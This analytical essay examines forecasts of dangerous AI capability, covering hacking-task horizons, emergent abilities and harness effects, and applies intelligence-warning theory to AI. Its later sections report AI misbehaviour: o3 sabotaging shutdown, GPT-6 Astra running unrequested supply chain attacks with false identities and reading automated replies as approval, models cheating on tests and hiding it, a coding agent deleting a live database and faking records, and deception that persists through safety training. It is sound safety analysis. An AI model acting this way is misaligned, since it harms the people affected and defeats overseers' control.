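The trend closest to a dangerous capability is the length of hacking tasks that frontier AI systems can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests these systems, first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that newer systems then exceeded the revised trend.

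With a doubling time of eight months, a defender would expect systems to handle tasks 2.8 times as long after a year. The revised doubling time of 4.7 months raises that to 5.9 times. The institute had the direction right from the beginning, but anyone who planned around its first estimate would have had too little time.

Individual forecasters have often made the same error. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Extending the long-run trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress seemed to be speeding up. Seven weeks later she judged her forecast much too low and guessed over 100 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, her first median was too low. But her correction may prove too high, since the reported doubling time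 would bring the best public system to only about 85 hours by the end of December.

Specialists with more information also missed the recent acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. In *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, a forecaster admits having completely failed to foresee Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's index.

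These confessions are weak evidence of a general bias, because people who predicted the pace correctly have less reason to write about it. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this problem by surveying AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) before the results are known. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

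A forecast based on a trend can be badly wrong when the method behind the trend changes. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, consider an older case. Their example is an analyst forecasting progress in the prediction of protein structures, which matters for defence against biological weapons. Between competitions held in 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that DeepMind's AlphaFold system achieved in 2020. Generous, Cook and Pruet think an analyst could have recognised that the pace was uncertain but would have had little sound basis for predicting a breakthrough within a few years.

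The evidence supports a weaker version of the optimist's premise. Public trends have pointed to AI's growing ability in software and hacking, including in ways that could do harm. When forecasters who relied on these trends were wrong, they mostly expected progress later than it came. A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps on single tasks, which makes them harder to forecast.

### Tests and real work

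Naam argues that the curves err in the opposite direction when systems do real work, overstating what they can do. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that systems complete real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. The horizons that analysts infer from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

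Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI measure task time differently. METR's human testers are new to each task, and an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Researchers may also give systems harder tasks as the systems improve, which would make success rates on tasks of a given length rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI warns that such changes could affect its figures.

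OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly by type of work. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

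The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months per doubling would push a forecast for real work back by about 18 months but leave it usable. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, dates from benchmarks will become steadily less useful for predicting real work.

Hacking may resemble benchmark tasks more than research does, because an intruder knows at once whether he has obtained the file, whereas a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea was good. METR's November update included a task in which AI systems designed new tests for AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Real networks are messier than test networks, and some have people defending them, but OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face without being told to. A planner worried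 about cyberattack therefore has less reason than an employer to discount the benchmark trend.

### Was strategic warning ever scarce?

A historian of surprise attack could accept all of this and still doubt that trends in AI progress give enough warning. The American government had strategic warning before both Pearl Harbor and 9/11, but it lacked either notice of the particular attack or the conviction to prepare without it, and trends provide neither.

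This objection holds for a particular attack. If a criminal group is preparing to use an AI system against a hospital, no trend in test scores will reveal the plan. But protecting against a capability depends less on such details. Generous and colleagues point out that it is often easier to give meaningful warning of a class of threats than to work out how to create such a threat. A hospital can repair its software without knowing who might attack it, and a developer can prepare safeguards before its systems reach a threshold.

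The rough timetable also has some value. A spread of 18 months is wide for a company that releases several models a year, but narrow for a defence ministry. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. All three dates in the table fall before then, so the ministry has reason to reconsider its plans whichever doubling time is right.

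Trends might even make disbelief harder to sustain. The Foreign Office researcher in Betts's story could deny every year that war was coming and be wrong only twice. Someone who predicted every year that AI systems would not improve much would have been wrong almost every time, and published scores would have shown the error within months. But leaders can ignore strategic warning for other reasons, and they may care most about whether a disaster will happen. Each year that systems improve without a disaster can make leaders more confident that none is coming, just as years of peace made the Foreign Office more confident that there would be no war.

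## Why a steady trend can still bring an unforeseen capability

A broad index of AI progress averages over many skills, but a dangerous act usually depends on a few particular ones, which can improve on a different schedule from the average. Researchers noticed this early in the history of large language models, and they still disagree about how sudden these improvements really are.

### The debate over emergent abilities

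*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how a language model's loss follows smooth scaling laws, while a single skill can appear abruptly. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. In one of its examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

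Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in smaller models' scores.

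Experts can misread a model's failure. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design might be to blame and proposed training one with a different design. Google later built PaLM, which had a similar design to GPT-3 but about three times as many parameters. PaLM scored above chance, so GPT-3's failure was not a sign of a lasting limit.

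In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the abruptness comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model earns credit only if all four digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 6%, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score about 66%. The skill may have improved steadily between the two, even though the score rises much more sharply.

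*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. On GPT-3's arithmetic, counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers made the sudden improvement gradual. Keeping the strict marking but using many more sums showed that even the smaller models sometimes succeeded. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

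In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". He and his coauthors were more cautious in their paper, where they wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection, having found that models could become better at assigning probability to the right answer while their test scores stayed at the level of guessing. But they could not tell from this how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

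Later experiments support parts of both positions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and gave them twelve tests. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical problems, scores were no better than guessing until the models' loss fell to about 2.2, and improved after that. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the two exam tests with methods that give partial credit. Its use for warning is limited because, although developers can predict loss, researchers learn where the threshold is only after a model has passed it.

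Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to do addition, using different random seeds, which set the arbitrary starting point of training. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when scored on a continuous scale. Two training runs with the same recipe can therefore produce models with quite different abilities.

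Schaeffer's later work weakens his reassurance. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined multiple-choice tests. For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer rose closely with computing power. This was true of only about 40% once the researchers compared the correct answer with the wrong ones on offer. To predict a score, a forecaster has to know how much probability the model will assign to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Scoring with partial credit did not solve the problem.

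The 2023 paper was probably right about many of the original examples, but Schaeffer's claim that people should see such abilities coming went beyond its evidence. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that scoring explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers also find sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings. Individual skills are hard to forecast even when there is no sharp jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks on which larger models got worse, improved erratically, showed no trend or suddenly improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still described reliable prediction of such skills as unsolved.

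### Why small improvements matter over many steps

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge whether an attack does harm, even if it may be a poor way to judge how well a model adds. An intruder who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to shut down a hospital's computers may do some damage along the way, but the main harm depends on finishing. If an ability looks sudden when scored by completion, it will seem sudden to the hospital's staff too.

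The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a task needs 50 steps, the system has the same probability p of getting each one right, and a single mistake ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing the task is p multiplied by itself 50 times:

P(complete) = p^50

If a task has 50 independent steps and a system must get every one right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing the task from about 0.5% (0.9^50) to about 60% (0.99^50).

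Raising a success rate from 90% to 99% cuts the number of failures to a tenth. The next table shows the effect of a steady trend in which the failure rate keeps halving.

| Failure rate per step | Success rate per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 99.375% | 73% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how many steps a system can complete at a chosen success rate s:

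H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, H is about 7 steps when p is 90% and about 69 when p is 99%. Each halving of the per-step failure rate roughly doubles H. A time horizon can therefore double at regular intervals while the success rate on one task rises steeply. If H doubled every 3.6 months, the pace reported for METR's horizon, the completion rate for the 50-step task would rise from 0.5% to 53% in about 11 months.

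In principle, a forecaster could anticipate such a capability by measuring success on each step, which is the useful part of Schaeffer's argument for anyone responsible for warning. Counting only completed tasks gives much less notice. At a completion rate of about 0.5%, ten attempts will all fail about 95% of the time, and a tester would need about 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. After ten failures, the tester cannot tell whether the system will never finish the task or would finish it half the time after three halvings of its error rate per step.

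Real tasks do not follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment kept the total correct through the fifteenth turn in fewer than half its attempts. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models did worse on later ones. The estimate p^50 is too high when mistakes lead to more mistakes in this way, and too low when a system notices and repairs its mistakes.

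A change in training can also make a large difference. Larger models still did worse after making mistakes, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. When Sinha and colleagues asked for several steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning first, could not complete four. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier models that did not reason first would have missed this improvement.

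### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI systems on a simulated 32-step network attack. In its results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, half of the attack, but very different systems could have that average. One might stop at step 16 every time and never finish. Another, more dangerous system might fail at the first step in nearly half its attempts and complete the attack in almost all the others. A defender who saw only the average might have concluded that AI was halfway to completing the attack, even if it could already do so in many attempts.

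The formula gives a rough idea of how small the improvement could have been. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 completed steps would mean about 95.3% success per step, and the system would finish about 22% of the time. To finish 30% of the time, it would need about 96.3% success per step, only one percentage point more.

Some steps of an attack are probably harder than others. If a system cannot do one of them, it cannot complete the attack, however skilled it is at the later steps. Once a new model can do that step, the completion rate may jump from zero to a much higher level. Testers can look for this by starting some attempts after the difficult step. If the system usually finishes from there, improving at that one step could be enough for it to complete the attack.

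Three successes in ten attempts is also an imprecise measurement, consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 30%, an attacker who could make three attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts were independent and the first failure did not alert the defenders.

This result is weak evidence against the optimist's premise about trends. The institute's cyber trend had already shown that AI systems were completing longer hacking tasks, and its step count had shown partial progress on this attack. Defenders therefore had strategic warning, but they could not tell from either measure that the next model would complete the attack.

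### Better software around the same model

A model's abilities also depend on the software that connects it to a task. This software, often called a harness, passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Engineers can improve a harness without retraining the model.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which people can solve every problem, show how large the effect can be. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the model on the same day in September: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

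The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, because it comes from a standard harness that does not favour any of them. The higher score is more useful for warning, because someone who wants to do harm has no reason to choose the standard harness if a better one is available.

A curve that relates ability to training compute cannot show when someone will write a better harness, the software through which a model works. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The original testers had underestimated the model because their elicitation was weak. But even a thorough test can go out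 of date if someone later writes a better harness.

Software can also help models with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested whether models could write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. When it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding software, its score fell much less as the sequences got longer. This matters for forecasting because small gains in reliability have their largest effects on tasks with many steps.

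Better software can also undermine the easier tests that developers set below a capability threshold to get early warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a new way of using a model could improve its performance on those tests and the dangerous task at the same time, leaving the developer no time to prepare. Testing more often would not help if the improvement came from a single software update.

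It is less clear how often this happens. Testers such as METR already give models suitable tools, so their trends include many past improvements in software. A harness also cannot make a model good at everything, and the 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 may be unusual. Still, developers can reduce the risk by repeating their tests whenever the software changes substantially, not only when they train a new model.

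### Dangers that nobody tests for

All of this assumes that somebody has chosen a skill to measure. Language models accept almost any request, so Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence can remain unknown until someone happens to ask about them. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players discovered that they could get the game to discuss any subject, and so use the model's general abilities. Tests of how well it told fantasy stories would not have revealed the dangers of those other abilities.

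Barnett and Thiergart add that AI systems learn from different material than people do, and in different ways, so experts may not know which unusual skills to look for. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might recognise biological threats that specialists had missed. They do not show that any model has done this, but the concern is reasonable because the specialists who design the tests would be the same people who had missed the threat.

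They also doubt that a dangerous ability must have a detectable precursor. The dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the milder one, or before it. Their argument shows that developers cannot count on a warning period, but not how often one will be missing. The older examples of sudden abilities may make the problem look worse than it is. GPT-3's accuracy at addition rose from 8% to 80% between two versions, one about 13 times the size of the other. Testing versions of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual rise, but only if someone had thought to test addition.

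Wei and colleagues regard tasks that models cannot yet do as the best candidates for future emergent abilities, and they found dozens in BIG-Bench on which even the largest models of the time did no better than guessing. As a partial solution, a developer could keep a similar list of dangerous tasks and test every new model on all of them. This would have revealed the change in Word in Context, whatever people believed about GPT-3's design, but it would not reveal a danger missing from the list.

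Even then, AI researchers have an advantage over people who study surprise attacks. Once researchers think of a new danger, they can design a test for it and run it on older models, if the developers have kept them. They may find that the ability had been growing for years, and start to forecast it. Historians of Pearl Harbor cannot go back to 1941 and collect evidence nobody thought to look for.

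## Capabilities and intentions, in states and in AI systems

Intelligence officers have long argued over whether to judge an opponent by his capabilities or his intentions. A similar problem arises with AI systems, because test scores measure what the systems can do but not what anyone will do with that ability. The argument would matter for AI even if software had no secret plans, because people with plans build and use AI systems, and the systems sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for.

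### The commander's rule and Grabo's answer

An old military precept holds that intelligence should estimate what an enemy can do, not what he intends to do. A CIA paper calls this one of the most useful doctrines in military intelligence. The paper defines a capability as a course of action, or a faculty for development, within the capacity of "the person or thing concerned". Enemy capabilities are the courses of action that the enemy could physically carry out and that would affect the commander's mission. Counting weapons is therefore not enough to estimate them. A hundred tanks may give the enemy no capability worth planning against if they are behind a river they cannot cross.

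People usually defend the rule by saying that capabilities change slowly and are easy to count. An army takes years to train and equip, while a ruler can change his mind overnight. Cynthia Grabo, the American warning analyst, agreed that political developments cannot be counted like tanks or aircraft, and added that governments find political deception much easier than military deception.

The main objection is that no government can afford to prepare for everything other countries are able to do. Britain and France have nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but American planners do not prepare for an attack by either because they are confident of both countries' intentions. The US Marine Corps doctrine *Intelligence Theory* tells officers to try to determine intentions as well as capabilities.

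Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a shortened version of a classified textbook from the early 1970s, accepted the rule of judging capabilities rather than intentions for commanders in the field but rejected it for governments. She thought that a commander who puts a guess about the enemy's intentions ahead of evidence of its capabilities is heading for disaster. Her example is the autumn of 1950, when American and allied forces advanced through North Korea without preparing for a Chinese attack because their leaders assumed that China did not intend to intervene. But presidents, legislators and the public expect intelligence services to tell them what other countries will do. After a surprise, they take little comfort from knowing that analysts had recognised the capability.

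Grabo also doubted that capabilities are easy to count. American analysts considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1950s. In 1950 China probably moved at least twice as many troops into Manchuria as most estimates indicated. Supplies, training and morale are even harder to assess. Intentions were sometimes clearer than capabilities. In Vietnam and Laos, prisoners and captured documents occasionally revealed the plans for a whole season, while analysts struggled to determine whether the units had enough supplies to carry them out.

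Grabo's solution was to infer intentions from capabilities. She called an extraordinary military build-up "often the single most important and valid indication of intent", because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. German commanders facing the Allied build-up across the English Channel in the spring of 1944, for example, had no good reason to doubt that the Allies meant to invade. Such an inference gives only a probability, since an opponent may get what he wants without fighting. The United States did not attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in 1962, but Grabo thought it probably would have if the Soviet Union had not agreed to remove the missiles.

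This part of her argument transfers least well to AI. A state assembles an invasion force to invade, or at least to threaten, but an AI system can become skilled at breaking into computers because its developer trained it to write and repair software. Even great skill of this kind may not be evidence of any hostile purpose.

### Whose intentions?

For AI, an "intention" could belong to the developer, the user or the system itself.

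Developers mostly intend to sell useful products. Warning depends on whether they will release a dangerous system, to whom and with what safeguards. Outsiders can learn much of this from published policies, although companies can change them. If the developer works for a rival state, finding out its purposes is ordinary intelligence work.

Hostile users are the closest equivalent to an enemy government, but there may be so many users that nobody needs to guess what any one of them intends. If one user in ten million would attempt a serious cyberattack when a system made it possible, a system with 500 million users would have about 50 such people. The developer can then follow the commander's rule and assume that somebody will use whatever ability it releases. If it instead gave the ability to 1,000 people chosen at random, the chance of including an attacker would be about one in 10,000.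 Restricting access makes individual intentions matter again, especially since attackers have the strongest reason to try to join the thousand.

Warning of danger from an AI system does not require settling the philosophical question of whether the system has intentions of its own. Evaluators can instead measure its propensity, which is how likely it is, in given circumstances, to do something it is able to do. They put the system in the same situation many times and count how often it takes that action.

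Measurements of an AI system's goals depend on the circumstances in which it is observed. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes an experiment with a simple computer game called CoinRun. Researchers trained an AI system on levels in which a coin always lay at the far right. The system learned to reach the coin every time, so an observer might have concluded that it wanted coins. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the system ran past it to the right-hand end. Its behaviour in training was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and only a new situation could show which one predicted its later behaviour.

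### What changes, and how fast

The belief that capabilities change slowly is wrong for AI. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and, unlike its earlier tests, no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The results came out in December, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets them out:

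| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Only a few months separated Sol from GPT-6 Astra. The institute attached many caveats to its results, including that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than intended. These are good reasons not to assume that Astra could break into any well-defended company. They matter less when comparing the models, since Sol presumably had the same easy start and still failed.

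An estimate of AI capability therefore goes out of date quickly. Engadget reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Grabo wrote that analysts often needed years to produce a fairly accurate account of a foreign army. That would be too slow for AI, but evaluators can repeat a test on the next model within days, for a few hundred dollars a run. For AI, the belief that capabilities are easy to count holds up better than the belief that they change slowly, although a test shows only the minimum a system can do.

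Propensities can change even faster, sometimes without retraining. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models could interfere with a script that was about to shut them down. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts. Telling the models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, although some models still interfered.

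Retraining can change a propensity more thoroughly. A developer can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, and someone with a copy of its weights can train it to accept them. But a change that evaluators see in tests may not extend to every situation. In another experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to behave deceptively under certain conditions. Extensive safety training did not remove the deceptive behaviour, and sometimes taught the models to recognise tests and hide the behaviour better.

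A foreign leader's change of mind is hard to detect because it happens in private. But a developer knows when it has retrained an AI system, so it at least knows when to repeat its measurements.

### Thresholds as the commander's rule

Capability thresholds apply the commander's rule to AI. The developer finds out what a system can do, assumes that somebody will want to do it, and adds safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced the kind of evidence this approach needs. The company reported that the model was significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both finding and exploiting software flaws.

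Some of its evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August. All were in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra managed to run code of its choosing far more often than Sol did, with much less computation. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

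These results concern only Astra's abilities, so they would support the same safeguards whether it attacked computers at every opportunity or only when told to. The main strength of a capability threshold is that people can act on it without first predicting anyone's behaviour.

As critics of the commander's rule pointed out, preparing for every possible use is expensive. With AI, some of the burden also falls on defenders, because an ability to find unreported flaws helps people repair them. OpenAI, for example, is telling the software's maintainers about the two that Astra found. Safeguards can treat defenders like attackers. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems in July, it ran into the guardrails on American frontier models and instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights.

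As with the tanks behind the river, capability depends on more than the weapon, so thresholds also depend on who the developer imagines using the system. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. A model might save a state laboratory months of work and still be of little use to an amateur with no equipment.

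The yes-or-no threshold in the Mythos 5 judgement also doesn't show how close the model is to crossing it. "Not reached" could describe a model that is years from helping with a novel weapon or one that is a single update away. For anyone who needs time to prepare, the qualification about well-resourced attackers is more useful than the verdict.

### An attack that nobody requested

The UK institute also examined what GPT-6 Astra would do without being told to attack anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the tests, which were run before the model's public release. The institute gave models a security task in a simulated environment and watched for attacks on software outside the task's scope. The models ran without the filters that normally block such activity.

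The most concerning attack was a supply chain attack, in which an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra created false identities to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

It would be easy to conclude that Astra is between four and five times as inclined to attack as Sol. But a completed attack requires ability as well as inclination:

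completion rate = attempt rate × success rate per attempt

Suppose, for illustration, that Sol succeeded in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 90%. Sol would then have attempted an attack in 31.5% of runs and Astra in 32.4%. Their propensity to attack would have been almost the same, and Astra's greater skill would have accounted for nearly all of the difference in their results. Skill probably doesn't explain all of the real difference, since the institute found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, but the 29.2% still partly measures capability.

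A count of attempts gives a purer measure of propensity. Axios reports that another of the institute's studies looked for attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The institute defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to achieve the task's goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

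OpenAI's own tests ranked Sol and Astra in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in the released product, Sol went beyond those targets in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI also reported in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office settings.

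Both sets of results could be right, because propensity depends on circumstances. OpenAI designed its evaluation around a failure it had already seen. Training could have taught Astra to respect limits in that kind of situation but not in the institute's simulation. The zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero, since even 100 clean trials would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a system that carries out millions of tasks would cause a great many incidents.

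The institute's figure has weaknesses too. Astra often sent requests for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. The older models never sent such requests, so a human supervisor would have had fewer chances to stop them. When the institute changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

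The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation, which the institute considers the main limitation of its results. The 29.2% is still evidence that a model can do well on its developer's propensity tests and yet do serious unrequested harm in a situation the developer did not test. I would not use it to predict how often Astra will attack somebody in ordinary use.

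### A military warning scheme for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to build warning indicators around the behaviour of AI systems. Its subject is loss of control, a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its permitted limits that its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues developed the scheme there from four private discussions with AI companies and outside researchers, two crisis exercises and follow-up interviews. They propose seven indicators:

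- Scheming: secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable users, or getting round human control with the help of people or other AI systems.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs by misrepresenting or omitting information.
- Self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or other outside help beyond what the operator allowed.
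- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, as the CoinRun system did.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually becoming less truthful or safe over successive periods of use.

Evidence of these behaviours then determines a warning level.

| Level | Main conditions |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
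| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
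| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied in February 2026. They report that all seven indicators had already appeared in some form, across experiments, academic research and real use. That seems to rule out levels 0 and 1, but the scheme does not make clear which of the remaining levels applied.

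One of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' own cases fits more than one level. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming), and level 3 requires only two together. With three indicators, concealment and real damage, the case also meets most of the first set of conditions for level 4. The wording doesn't specify whether all the conditions must hold at once, so it is unclear whether the case reaches that level.

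The levels also rise with the number of incidents, even if the rate stays the same. Suppose systems cause one incident in every million tasks. Ten million tasks would produce about ten incidents, and a billion would produce about a thousand. The warning could move from "isolated" to "widespread" although no system had become more likely to misbehave. The higher level would reflect more harm, but a government could mistake wider use of AI for a change in the technology, and the two call for different responses.

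Grabo valued indicator lists mostly for what analysts learned by compiling them, and warned that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major mobilisation would involve only a small fraction of the items on a comprehensive list. American agencies gave up sorting most indicators into early and late ones, because events did not follow the expected order. For example, some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border, ready to move, since May. An AI scheme whose levels run from laboratory findings to emergency faces the same risk, because a serious loss of control might skip the middle levels.

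Analysts could check her lists against what armies had done before real invasions, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia led them to refine several indicators. But nobody has yet observed a complete loss of control of the kind in the scheme, so nobody knows which of the seven behaviours would precede one. Some of the present examples also look doubtful. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code written by coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of AI-generated files. Those flaws could come from a lack of skill, in which case better systems would produce fewer of them.

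The military vocabulary causes a further problem because it assumes that an opponent is choosing what to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the US military's definition of an indicator, which covers information about what an adversary intends or is able to do. The accompanying definition of an indication mentions only a potential enemy's intention. The institute's own definition sensibly drops the adversary and refers to behaviours that could signal progress towards a loss of control.

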